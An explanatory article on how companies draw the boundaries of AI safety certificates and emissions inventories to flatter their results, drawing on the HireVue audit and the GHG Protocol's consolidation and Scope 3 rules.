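# Boundary Drawing and Scope Gaming in AI Safety Assurance

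## What the scope of an AI safety certificate is

An AI safety certificate is a written statement from an outside body that an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, meets a set of stated requirements. It applies only to the organisation, sites, systems, activities and roles listed in its scope statement, which are the ones the assessor examined. It is not evidence about the safety of anything outside that boundary. The company under assessment usually draws the boundary itself, so it can engage in scope gaming, which means drawing the boundary to improve the reported result without making anything safer. Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions face a similar choice, and accountants, companies and campaigners have argued over the rules for it since 2001.

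### Assurance, certification and audit

Assurance is the broadest of the three terms. An assessor gathers evidence and then states whether a claim or a system meets given criteria. Accountants who do this for anything other than historical financial accounts follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement.

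Certification is assurance that ends in a certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as a statement of conformity by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The standard defines an audit as the process of collecting information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand, so an audit can end without a certificate. ISO's web page *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. UKAS, Britain's accreditation service, has been developing such checks for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages AI.

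The ISO vocabulary defines scope as the range or characteristics of the objects that the statement covers. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), written for assurance of sustainability reports, divides scope into parts that apply equally well to AI. A reader needs to know which disclosures the conclusion addresses, whose activities fall inside the boundary (one company, its group, or also its suppliers and customers), what period it covers, and whether the assurance is limited or reasonable.

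The rules for AI assurance are less settled. BABL AI (2025), an auditing firm, noted in its letter of assurance on a model's bias testing that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. It described its task as giving an opinion on the company's own assertions about that testing. An auditor in that position can work carefully and still never examine a question that the assertions leave out.

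### Who pays, and who writes the scope

The company under assessment often pays the assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations that assess AI rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the developers of the most capable models. It warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may start rubber-stamping. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead, but the paper found too little evidence to recommend any of these. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in British AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and described the quality of their goods and services as unclear.

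The client has more say than the assessor over the scope, although the two formally agree it and record it in an engagement letter. In Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement*, first published in 2019, Pieter Conradie of the University of Pretoria wrote that management determines the scope of assurance on sustainability reports. Assurers who wanted a wider scope hesitated to press for it because the client could go to a less scrupulous competitor. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, usually under contracts that outsiders never see.

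Professional standards give the assessor grounds to refuse. Under IAASB rules, an engagement needs a "rational purpose", and the assessor may consider whether the client wants to exclude something and why. The 2025 guide adds that it would generally be inappropriate to select only the parts that are easier to assure or that make the company look good. Conradie, published by Chartered Accountants Worldwide, reads the standard more strictly and says that an assessor who suspects relevant information is missing from the scope cannot accept the job. The standard itself only lists exclusions among the considerations that may be relevant. The rule took effect in December 2015, but more than three years later Conradie reported that practitioners had not changed their practice to match.

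### What readers take a badge to mean

The UK government observed that the organisation that assures an AI product matters as much to the public as the process. If so, a respected name can influence readers more than the paragraph describing what its staff examined. The audit of HireVue, an American company whose software scores job applicants, is a well-documented case.

HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, for an algorithmic audit, which ORCAA carried out in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software analysed recorded interview answers and game results to score eight competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. Employers then ranked the candidates, interviewed the top group in person, rejected the bottom group, and had a human review the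 rest. ORCAA wrote that this was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. The audit left out custom assessments, which predict an outcome the client picks, such as sales or performance review scores. ORCAA also cautioned that the use it examined was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the same assessment "a representative use case" and quoted the main finding as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In ORCAA's report, which is about the ready-made assessments, the sentence begins with "The assessments". Replacing "The" with the company's name extends the finding to everything HireVue sold as "assessments".

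Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from a sound finding about one part of it. The HireVue release invited this error, but we can't tell from it how many readers made it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, uses another term, "audit washing", for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system.

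### Four ways a risk can fall outside

Another legal entity may control the system that poses a risk. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers sometimes transfer a custom model to a data centre that a customer controls. A certificate for the developer's own sites and staff would not cover that copy, even though the developer trained it.

The problem can be in a supplier's component. When ORCAA reported, HireVue was still working with a transcription vendor to learn how applicants' accents might influence their scores. If the vendor's software mistranscribes some accents, the error can affect an applicant's score even if HireVue's own models are fair. The problem is more serious when the supplier's component is the AI model itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

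A provider can also disclaim a use. HireVue tested its assessments for adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower pass rate for one demographic group. Where the results were inconclusive, it recommended that employers not use the assessment to disqualify candidates. An employer can ignore that advice and reject applicants anyway, and the provider can then say the product was never meant for that use.

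Finally, the harm can arise at a stage or date that the assessor did not examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that current external assurance largely does not cover developers' internal use of powerful models before release. Brundage's group says an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the filters, tools and instructions around a model even when the model stays the same. ORCAA audited HireVue in April and May 2020, but HireVue did not announce the result until January 2021.

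### Telling honest narrowing from gaming

Every scope leaves something out, often for good reasons. Assessors have limited time and skills, and a company may want to fix one area before it pays for a check of the next. The 2025 guide from the IAASB describes a water company that reports on many things, including customer satisfaction, leaks and value for money, but asks for assurance only on drinking water and wastewater. Customers have complained about the drinking water, and the regulator is investigating the wastewater. The scope is very narrow, but it directs the assessor to the areas with reported problems, and the IAASB accepts that it may have a rational purpose.

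One test of a certificate's scope is whether the excluded items are riskier than the included ones. IAASB suggests much the same check when it tells assessors to consider whether a client has more significant programmes with worse outcomes that it is not reporting on. The scope of HireVue's audit probably fails this test. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a "challenging" case, but *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, concluded that the audit missed the types of model most likely to produce biased outcomes. That is plausible because a custom assessment may learn from performance reviews, which can carry old workplace biases into the model. Neither ORCAA nor Brookings measured the difference, so the conclusion rests on that reasoning. Brookings contrasts the case with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company,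 in which researchers at Northeastern University examined seven models, some of them drawn at random from recent clients. Random selection makes it much harder for a company to keep its worst model out of the audit.

An exclusion passes the disclosure test if readers learn of it where the company shows the badge. ORCAA set out the audit's limits at the start of its report. HireVue's release named the one assessment and linked to the report, but it omitted the limits and contradicted the warning about representativeness. Brookings adds that HireVue put the audit behind a nondisclosure agreement. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), HireVue said in its defence that it had not limited ORCAA's access to information in any way. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the audit's scope, since an auditor with unlimited access to one product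 line still knows little about the others.

The timing test is whether the boundary moved after the result became unwelcome. IAASB forbids the assessor to accept a change of terms without reasonable justification, or to disregard evidence from before a change. A client also may not drop from reasonable to limited assurance merely because the evidence for the stronger conclusion could not be found. HireVue appears to pass this test because ORCAA defined the use case first, before it interviewed anyone about possible failures.

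The tests differ in how much an outsider can check. Anyone can compare a badge with its scope statement. Judging the risk of excluded systems takes knowledge that the company mostly keeps to itself, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a boundary was moved because earlier drafts and failed assessments stay private. Failing the risk test also doesn't prove gaming, since a company's riskiest system may be its newest and not yet ready to be assessed. The company can say so beside the badge, and if it doesn't, that innocent explanation becomes harder to believe. HireVue's conduct looks more like overselling a narrow audit than hiding a known failure.

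### An invented example with ten systems

Suppose a company runs ten AI systems. Nine are simple tools that each carry 1 unit of expected harm (the probability of harm multiplied by its size), and the tenth is an autonomous agent that carries 11, for a total of 20. The company certifies three of the simple tools and advertises the badge. The certificate covers 30% of its systems but only 3 of the 20 units of expected harm, or 15%. The excluded systems average about 2.4 units each, against 1 for the included ones, so the company fails the risk test.

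The sums of money in this example are also invented. The badge brings in £100,000 of extra business whatever it covers. Making a simple tool meet the standard costs £10,000, and making the agent meet it costs £80,000.

| Systems certified | Share by count | Share by expected harm | Cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple tool | 10% | 5% | £10,000 | £90,000 |
| Three simple tools | 30% | 15% | £30,000 | £70,000 |
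| All nine simple tools | 90% | 45% | £90,000 | £10,000 |
| The agent alone | 10% | 55% | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| The agent and two simple tools | 30% | 65% | £100,000 | £0 |
| All ten | 100% | 100% | £170,000 | −£70,000 |

The company's gain is the value of the badge minus the cost of certifying the systems in its scope. The badge is worth the same whatever the scope, so the company can raise its gain only by lowering the cost. Expected harm does not affect the gain, so the company does best to certify only the system that is cheapest to certify, or the three cheapest if buyers expect at least three. The share of systems certified is a poor guide to the share of harm covered, since two scopes that each cover 30% of the systems cover 15% and 65% of the harm.

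Bringing the agent into line can be good value for the public. If bringing a system into line halves its expected harm, each unit of harm removed costs £20,000 for a simple tool and about £14,500 for the agent. The company still leaves the agent out of the certificate's scope, and it can do so without intending to deceive anyone.

This result assumes that the company earns the same from the badge whatever it covers. If buyers instead paid £10,000 for each unit of expected harm inside the scope, certifying the agent would earn £110,000 and cost £80,000, while certifying each simple tool would only break even. The company would then certify the agent first. But buyers can pay this way only if they know roughly how much harm each system carries, and they can't learn that from a scope statement that lists three product names.

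## How carbon accounting drew the boundary of a company

A company that reports its greenhouse gas emissions must first decide which factories, ships and offices count as its own. This is easy if it owns everything it runs, but harder for an oil company that owns 40% of one field and operates another on behalf of its partners. Carbon accountants wrote three rules for drawing the boundary. A company can choose which rule to use, but it can't simply list the sites it would like to count, as it often can in the scope statement of an AI certificate.

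The rules come from the *Corporate Standard* of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business group, launched the Protocol as a partnership in 1998. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), the first edition came out in 2001, and a revised edition followed in 2004 after two years of work on what companies had learned from using the first. The 2004 rules still apply, and far more companies now depend on them. More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental information in 2025 through CDP, a disclosure platform. IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), requires companies to measure emissions by the *Corporate Standard*,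 and more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting IFRS S2 or have proposed to.

### The three consolidation rules

In accounting, consolidation means adding subsidiaries' figures to their parent's, so that the group appears as one business. In the 2004 standard, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) and the World Resources Institute gave companies three ways to consolidate emissions.

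Under **equity share**, a company counts an operation's emissions "according to its share of equity in the operation". If it owns 30% of a cement works, it normally counts 30% of the emissions. The percentage is meant to reflect the company's share of the risks and rewards, so if that share differs from its legal ownership, the company uses the share of risks and rewards.

Under **financial control**, a company counts all of an operation's emissions if it can "direct the financial and operating policies" of the operation "with a view to gaining economic benefits from its activities". The company's accountants have usually settled this already, because they had to decide whether to include the operation in full in the group accounts as a subsidiary. A company can have financial control with less than half of the shares.

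Under **operational control**, a company counts all of an operation's emissions if it has "the full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" there. The company with this authority is nearly always the one that runs the site. It doesn't need authority over every decision, and a big investment will probably still need its partners' approval.

The two definitions of control overlap because both refer to operating policies. Under a strict reading, one company can't direct a plant's operating policies while another has full authority over them. In practice, financial control is determined from the group accounts and operational control from the operating contract, so different companies can have each kind of control.

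Each rule suited an existing practice or an expected one. BP reported by equity share, which included operations that other companies ran and kept its boundary close to the one in its financial accounts. Royal Dutch/Shell chose operational control, which kept its emissions data in line with its health, safety and environmental reporting. Control does not always follow ownership in the oil and gas industry, where a group may run a venture while holding less than half of its capital, or hold a majority and be unable to run it because a minority partner has a board veto. Governments also had reason to prefer operational control, since whoever operates a plant generally has to comply with the regulations. Financial control suited people who expected emissions to appear in company accounts one day as liabilities.

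### Why the company chooses

WBCSD and its partner recommended none of the three for voluntary public reporting, because companies report for different purposes and these favour different rules. A company that profits from an activity should arguably take its share of the emissions, which favours equity share. Equity share also gives the fullest view of financial risk, because a shareholder with no control over a venture may still have to pay part of its carbon costs.

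On the other hand, managers can answer only for what they control, so a control rule is better for a company that wants to track their performance. The data are also cheaper to collect, since a minority shareholder may struggle to get figures from a plant that someone else runs. Under operational control, however, an auditor is unlikely to have a list of financial assets against which to check that the company has included every site it operates.

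The standard encourages companies to calculate their emissions under both equity share and one of the control rules, but doesn't require it. The whole group must use the rule the parent picks, so a company can't apply equity share to its dirtiest plant and operational control to the rest.

WBCSD also accepted that two partners with different rules might both count the same emissions. It wrote that this "may not matter" in voluntary reporting if each company adequately discloses its rule, but that it would matter in an emissions trading scheme. The passage covers only double counting, but the same freedom to choose rules can also result in neither partner counting the emissions.

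### One joint venture under three rules

Suppose that a joint venture emits 1,000,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from its own chimneys. Company A owns 40% of the venture and operates the plant. Company B owns 60% and consolidates the venture in its accounts. The emissions belong in somebody's Scope 1, the category for emissions from a company's own sources. (Scope 2 is for the energy a company buys, and Scope 3 is for the rest of its value chain.)

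| Rule that both companies use | A's Scope 1 (tonnes) | B's Scope 1 (tonnes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Financial control | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Operational control | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The total is right if both companies use the same rule, but nothing requires them to. The next table shows A and B's combined reported total for each pair of choices.

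| | B uses equity share | B uses financial control | B uses operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A uses equity share** | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 400,000 |
| **A uses financial control** | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **A uses operational control** | 1,600,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose A runs the venture and B consolidates it. If A picks financial control and B picks operational control, neither reports any of the venture's emissions in Scope 1. Each can correctly cite the other's role to justify the omission, and both have followed the standard.

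If the two companies chose their rules at random, the total would average 1,000,000 tonnes over the nine combinations, because the overcounts and undercounts cancel out. But companies don't choose at random. Financial control gives A its lowest figure and operational control gives B its lowest, so if each company wants to report as little as possible, neither reports the emissions. This can happen without collusion and with any ownership percentages, as long as one company operates the venture and another consolidates it.

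A company must use one rule throughout its group, which limits how much it can gain by choosing the rule. Suppose there is a second venture of the same size with the roles reversed, so that A owns 60% and consolidates it while B owns 40% and operates it. Each company now reports 1,000,000 tonnes from the two ventures together, whichever rule it picks. A company gains from the choice only if its ventures don't offset each other in this way, for instance if it operates many that it does not consolidate. That is most likely in oil and gas, where WBCSD warned that the choice between the control rules could have "substantial consequences". WBCSD thought the two control rules usually give the same result in other industries.

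Joint financial control, where neither partner can direct the venture alone, is an exception. Each partner then counts its equity share, even if it has chosen to report by financial control. If A and B had joint financial control, A would report 400,000 tonnes under that approach instead of none, and the worst combination would miss 600,000 tonnes instead of the whole million.

Deloitte's *Control Approach*, a guide for companies that apply the standard, gives an example of a company with four joint ventures, one of them under joint financial control. When the company switches its accounting from financial to operational control, the share of emissions it counts rises from 50% to 100% in the jointly controlled venture and from nothing to 100% in another, and falls from 100% to nothing in the other two. Deloitte adds that the company would consider its share of any excluded venture when it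 reports Scope 3, under investments. A and B could each do the same with their shares of the missing million tonnes, but Scope 3 is optional under the 2004 standard.

Emissions can also go uncounted when all the partners use the same rule. Under the operational control rule, no partner counts a venture that is under joint financial control but sets its own operating policies, because no partner has operational control over it. The standard gives a similar example, in which a fictional chemicals group called Holland Industries owns 56% of Nallo, a venture that controls its own policies and that Holland does not consolidate. Holland counts 56% of Nallo's emissions under the equity share rule and none under either control rule.

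Still, a company's choice of rule is weak evidence of its motives. According to *Determine Organizational Boundaries*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, operational control is the most common choice and often brings the most assets into the inventory. A company that wanted the smallest possible emissions total would often do better with another rule.

### What the revision would change

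The GHG Protocol reopened the question with a public survey between November 2022 and March 2023. Some respondents wanted to keep the options, and others wanted one compulsory rule. In 2024, a technical working group (TWG) of 58 members from companies, consultancies, governments, universities and campaign groups took up the revision. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress update published that December, sets out the group's provisional answer.

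The group would drop equity share, which only 2% of the companies that disclosed emissions publicly to CDP in 2023 had used. It also expected little information to be lost, because a company would count all the emissions of the businesses it consolidates and report its percentage share of the others' emissions in Scope 3, which the draft makes compulsory.

Companies would then be advised to use financial control, which would have a simpler definition. A company would have financial control over whatever it consolidates in its financial statements. Investors could compare a company's emissions with its revenue and know that both figures cover the same businesses. However, the choice of accounting standard could move emissions from one scope to another. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026), a set of slides for a July 2026 meeting, gives the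 example of a parent company that owns an investment business. Under international accounting rules, the parent consolidates the companies in the investment portfolio, so their emissions go into its Scope 1 and 2, whereas under American rules they go into its Scope 3. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026), 36 of 47 members nevertheless thought the definition good enough for investment businesses, with one opposed and ten abstaining.

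The new definition would also narrow the exception for joint control. Under the draft, a company would count a joint venture's emissions in Scope 3 if it uses the equity method for the venture, recording only its share of the venture's profits and net assets. If two partners each own half of a venture and both use the equity method, neither would count the venture's emissions in Scope 1, even if both followed the recommended rule.

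Operational control would remain available as an alternative. The group found "full authority" too vague and replaced it with "power or practical ability" to direct or implement an operation's policies, processes or day-to-day activities, particularly those that affect emissions. Formal ownership and authority would no longer determine who has control. If several parties are involved, the one with the greatest ability would count as the controller. This might bring a venture like Nallo inside Holland's boundary, although Holland could reply that Nallo's own managers have the greatest ability. The group decided that some judgement was acceptable if clear guidance came with it.

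Under the draft, a company that uses financial control should also report separately the emissions from operations that it runs but does not consolidate, if financial control alone gives an inadequate picture. A company that departs from either recommendation must explain why, and the explanation should compare what falls under each kind of control. In such standards, "must" (or "shall") indicates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.

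Under the draft, A and B could still leave the whole million tonnes out of Scope 1 if A followed the recommendation and B used operational control. But B would have to explain why it had not used financial control, and its comparison should reveal the venture it left out. A should also report the million tonnes alongside its inventory. Anyone who compared only the headline totals would miss the emissions, though they would probably find them by reading both reports in full.

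The working group argued over whether those extra emissions belonged in the total. In an earlier poll of 45 members, 23 wanted the emissions included in the inventory and 17 supported reporting them separately. The smaller group responsible for boundaries kept them separate so that each inventory would follow one rule. By July 2026, 38 of 49 members supported the proposed text, nine of them with minor edits.

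The wording had softened by July. The December text applied when financial control "fails to provide" a fair picture, while the July text applied if the extra reporting "enables" one. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026), one member objected that the earlier test was clearer and easier to audit. The objection is a good one, because an auditor can look for a large operation missing from an inventory but will find it much harder to contradict a company that considers its inventory fair enough already.

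### One rule or several

The main argument for a single rule is that it would make companies' totals comparable for investors. If one oil company counts what it operates and another counts what it consolidates, a difference between their totals may reflect the rules more than the emissions. A single rule would also remove the temptation to pick whichever rule gives the lower figure, and it would prevent the mismatch between A and B. The working group considered making financial control compulsory, as well as advising every company to report under both kinds of control.

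It settled on a recommendation partly because other bodies base their own requirements on the *Corporate Standard*, and those requirements differ. When the December update came out, the European climate reporting standard required financial control, while IFRS S2 let companies choose. By July 2026 the European rules were due to allow all three approaches. If the GHG Protocol had imposed one rule, some companies might have had to keep a second set of figures to satisfy a regulator.

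The other reason is that no single rule suits every company. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #11* (2025), a set of slides from November 2025, warns that the two control boundaries can diverge significantly. Under financial control, a company that runs many plants for other owners would appear to have almost no emissions, even though its staff decide how those plants operate. Of the 47 working group members who responded, 86% supported the compromise, as did all 11 responding members of the board that approves the standard, though five of those 11 wanted minor edits. But after strong opposition, the group dropped a proposal to let companies follow whatever rule their local law required.

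These are good reasons to let companies publish figures under either control rule, but weaker reasons to let a company publish only one set. If A and B each published both sets, the missing emissions would appear in both companies' reports.

Two sets of figures would cost more to produce, and some companies would bear more of that cost than others. A has the fuel records for the plant it runs, but B may have to ask A for them. One member of the working group pointed out that a company using financial control may not have direct access to the underlying data. Another described the work of moving emissions between Scope 3 and Scopes 1 and 2 for different regulators. This burden is a fair objection for a small company with dozens of minority partners, but a much less persuasive one for a large company whose single joint venture emits a million tonnes.

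### Leasing instead of owning

Almost any company can lease a vehicle, which is easier than setting up a joint venture with lawyers and a willing partner. According to EPA's guidance on the present rules, a company that uses an asset under a finance lease, which resembles a purchase, counts all of the asset's emissions whichever boundary rule it uses. Under an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary renting, the company counts them only if it uses the operational control rule and controls the asset. Two hauliers with identical rented lorries can therefore report very different Scope 1 totals.

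At the working group's meeting on 16 July 2026, one member worried that companies could lower their reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, without changing the emissions themselves. Leasing in order to lower the reported figures would be a very simple form of scope gaming.

Financial accountants now ask whether a lease gives the customer a "right of use", meaning that the customer gets substantially all the economic benefits of a particular asset and can direct how it is used. If so, the customer generally puts the asset on its balance sheet. There are exemptions for leases of up to 12 months and for low-value items such as office equipment. These exemptions save accountants work but are unrelated to emissions. The slides mention a company that runs its vehicle fleet on a series of short leases, and another that rents a generator for a site with no grid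 connection.

A task force of six volunteers offered three options:

- **Option A, balance sheet.** Whoever has the asset on its balance sheet counts the emissions in Scope 1 and 2. The other party counts them in Scope 3.
- **Option B, right of use.** Whoever has the right to use the asset counts the emissions in Scope 1 and 2, even if the lease is exempt from the balance sheet.
- **Option C, depends on the control rule.** Companies that report by financial control follow option A, and companies that report by operational control follow option B.

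Suppose a company owns 100 vans that emit 1,000 tonnes a year in total. It sells them to a leasing firm and rents them back for 11 months at a time, and its accountants accept that these are short-term leases. Under option A, the company's Scope 1 emissions from the vans fall to zero, even though its drivers still drive the same routes. Under option B, they stay at 1,000 tonnes. Under option C, they fall to zero if the company uses financial control and stay at 1,000 tonnes if it uses operational control. With three-year leases, the vans would be on the company's balance sheet, and all three options would give 1,000 tonnes. The loophole is therefore mostly limited to short leases, which makes it narrower than the general worry about leasing.

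Option A matches companies' financial accounts and uses records they already keep. It is hardest on companies that lease assets out, such as property companies. Some of them now report emissions from leased assets in Scope 3 and might have to move them into Scopes 1 and 2. Option B is close to current practice and agrees with the European standards adopted on 3 July 2026, which make the user of a leased asset responsible for its impacts during the lease. It departs from financial accounting, mainly for companies that lease assets out.

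Option C is closest to the existing standard and to the advice of the ISSB's technical staff. But the slides concede it "could create a loophole" for companies that pick their control rule to get a more favourable result. They suggest the duty to give reasons could deal with this. That duty would make the choice visible, but the 1,000 tonnes would still be missing from Scope 1.

Some members pointed out that emissions missing from Scopes 1 and 2 would generally still appear in Scope 3. Others replied that Scope 3 gets less scrutiny. One suggested stricter Scope 3 disclosure for companies whose main business is leasing, and several agreed.

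The polls didn't settle anything.

| Poll | Option A | Option B | Option C | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live vote on 16 July (42 members) | 13 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Same question, with later survey replies (49 members) | 14 | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| First choices in a ranking on 4 August | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Each option came first once. In the August ranking, option C also had the most last places, with 12, against seven for option A and six for option B. Option B had also led an earlier poll of the smaller boundaries group, with 47% of 19 responses. Option B therefore looks like the easiest for most members to accept, but the polls were non-binding and had few voters. The task force was due to bring a final proposal to the whole group in the autumn.

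### The merger with ISO's standard

On 29 July 2026, between those two meetings, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would combine its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, ISO's standard for measuring an organisation's greenhouse gas emissions. The two bodies had formed a partnership in September 2025. They plan a single standard under both names that covers all three scopes and includes new rules on market instruments such as commodity certificates. Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, said that this would simplify reporting and reduce duplication.

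The merger delays the new boundary rules by about a year. In December 2025, the GHG Protocol expected to publish a full draft for public consultation in mid-2026 and the finished standard by the end of 2027. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reported that the organisation had postponed that draft in favour of a unified one. The consultation is now planned for the second quarter of 2027, and publication is estimated for the fourth quarter of 2028. If the partners decide to test the draft with companies first, the process will take longer.

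ISO's members also have to agree, with at least two-thirds of the relevant committee's permanent members voting in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Members could raise equity share again at that stage, because ISO guidance from 2025 still lists it as an approach organisations may choose.

The GHG Protocol says all of the draft text is subject to change and tells companies not to rely on it. Until the new standard replaces the 2004 edition, a company can still choose any of the three rules.

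## How carbon accounting brought in suppliers and customers

All three consolidation rules draw a boundary around what a company owns or controls, and in many industries most emissions fall outside it. Coal mining is an extreme case. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011) gives the example of a mining company that emits 5 tonnes of greenhouse gases by digging, processing and moving its coal. A power station then emits 100 tonnes by burning it. The mining company doesn't own or run the power station, so it reports 5 tonnes in Scope 1.

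Other industries show the same pattern less starkly. BASF, a chemical company, calculated that the goods and services it bought in 2009 accounted for 24% of its Scope 3 emissions and 20% of its emissions in all three scopes, which implies that Scope 3 made up about five-sixths of the total. National Grid, an electricity and gas company, found that its largest source of Scope 3 emissions by far was customers' use of what it sold. *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Standard*, GHG Protocol's web page introducing the standard, states that most corporate emissions come from Scope 3 sources.

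Scope 3 reporting is optional under the 2004 standard, so an oil company can publish the emissions from its employees' flights and leave out those from burning the petrol it sells. The 2011 standard makes Scope 3 reporting compulsory, but only for companies that choose to follow it.

### Fifteen categories and their minimum boundaries

The 2011 standard divides Scope 3 into 15 categories and gives each a minimum boundary, which is the least that a company should count.

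| Category | Minimum boundary |
|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | All emissions from raw materials up to delivery |
| 2. Capital goods, such as machinery and buildings | All emissions from raw materials up to delivery |
| 3. Fuel and energy not in Scopes 1 and 2 | Producing and moving the fuel, plus electricity lost in the grid |
| 4. Upstream transport and distribution | Carriers' Scope 1 and 2 |
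| 5. Waste from operations | Waste companies' Scope 1 and 2 |
| 6. Business travel | Carriers' Scope 1 and 2 |
| 7. Employee commuting | Employees' and carriers' Scope 1 and 2 |
| 8. Assets the company rents from others | Scope 1 and 2 from running the asset |
| 9. Downstream transport and distribution | Carriers', distributors' and retailers' Scope 1 and 2 |
| 10. Processing of sold products | Processors' Scope 1 and 2 |
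| 11. Use of sold products | Users' direct emissions over the product's expected life |
| 12. Disposal of sold products | Waste companies' Scope 1 and 2 |
| 13. Assets the company rents to others | Tenants' Scope 1 and 2 |
| 14. Franchises | Franchisees' Scope 1 and 2 |
| 15. Investments | For a shareholding, the company's share of the emissions |

Categories 1 to 8 are "upstream" and cover what the company buys, while categories 9 to 15 are "downstream" and mostly cover what it sells. The division depends on who pays, not on which way the goods travel. If a manufacturer pays a haulier to deliver its products to a shop, the haulier's emissions go in category 4, because the manufacturer has bought a service. If the shop pays, they go in category 9.

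Minimum boundaries keep a company from having to trace its suppliers' suppliers indefinitely. For a business flight, it must count the airline's fuel but may leave out the building of the aeroplane. For steel it buys, it must count back to the iron ore, because much of the pollution comes from making the material. For products it sells, it must count the energy they use directly but may leave out indirect use, such as heating the water people use with soap.

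In each year's report, a carmaker counts the emissions from all the fuel that the cars it sold that year will ever burn, so part of its Scope 3 total is a forecast. GHG Protocol says its Scope 3 standard is not designed for comparing Scope 3 emissions between companies, since differences may come from the method or from the companies' size and structure.

A company may also leave out any activity inside the minimum boundary if it lists the exclusion in its public report and justifies it. It should not exclude an activity if doing so would make the inventory less relevant to its readers, but the standard sets no numerical limit. Assurance providers can assess how much an exclusion matters, but the standard doesn't require a company to hire one.

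### Where an asset goes when it leaves Scope 1

Scope 3 also covers some of the emissions that the consolidation rules leave out. If companies A and B both kept their joint venture out of Scope 1 but followed the 2011 standard, they would report the missing million tonnes in category 15, with 400,000 in A's report and 600,000 in B's.

GHG Protocol's March progress update, *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), describes a draft revision that would change these figures. A shareholder would count emissions in proportion to its share of a business's combined equity and debt. If lenders had supplied half of the venture's funding, A would count 200,000 tonnes, B 300,000 and the lenders the other 500,000. This would treat shareholders and lenders alike, but the lenders' half would go unreported if they published no Scope 3 figures.

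Rented assets go in category 8 for the company that uses them and category 13 for the company that owns them, unless they are already in that company's Scope 1 or 2. Franchises go in category 14. In each case, the minimum boundary covers only the emissions from running the asset, so moving an asset to Scope 3 can reduce the company's reported total as well as change where the emissions are listed.

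Suppose that a burger chain owns a restaurant that emits 100 tonnes a year through its gas and electricity, and that producing its food emits another 900. The chain reports 100 tonnes in Scopes 1 and 2 and 900 in category 1. It then hands the restaurant to a franchisee, who buys the same food from the same farms. The chain must now report the franchisee's 100 tonnes, but the 900 tonnes from the food are the franchisee's Scope 3 emissions and fall outside the minimum boundary. (They would stay in the chain's category 1 if the chain bought the food and sold it on to the franchisee.)

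The March 2026 draft would close this gap for investments by requiring companies to include the Scope 3 emissions of the businesses they invest in. The working group was still reviewing the boundaries of the other categories. The draft also proposed a category 16 for activities that a company earns money from but never buys, sells or owns, such as brokerage and brand licensing. Insurance and underwriting would move there from category 15. Reporting in category 16 would be optional except for oil and gas distributors.

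### Counting the same tonne four times

One company's Scope 3 emissions are always somebody else's Scope 1 emissions. The coal example has two more companies in it. A utility buys all 100 megawatt-hours that the power station generates, loses 10 in its wires and delivers 90 to a consumer. Under the 2011 standard, the four companies report these emissions, in tonnes:

| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total |
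|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Power station | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| Utility | 0 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Consumer | 0 | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| **Sum** | **105** | **100** | **215** | **420** |

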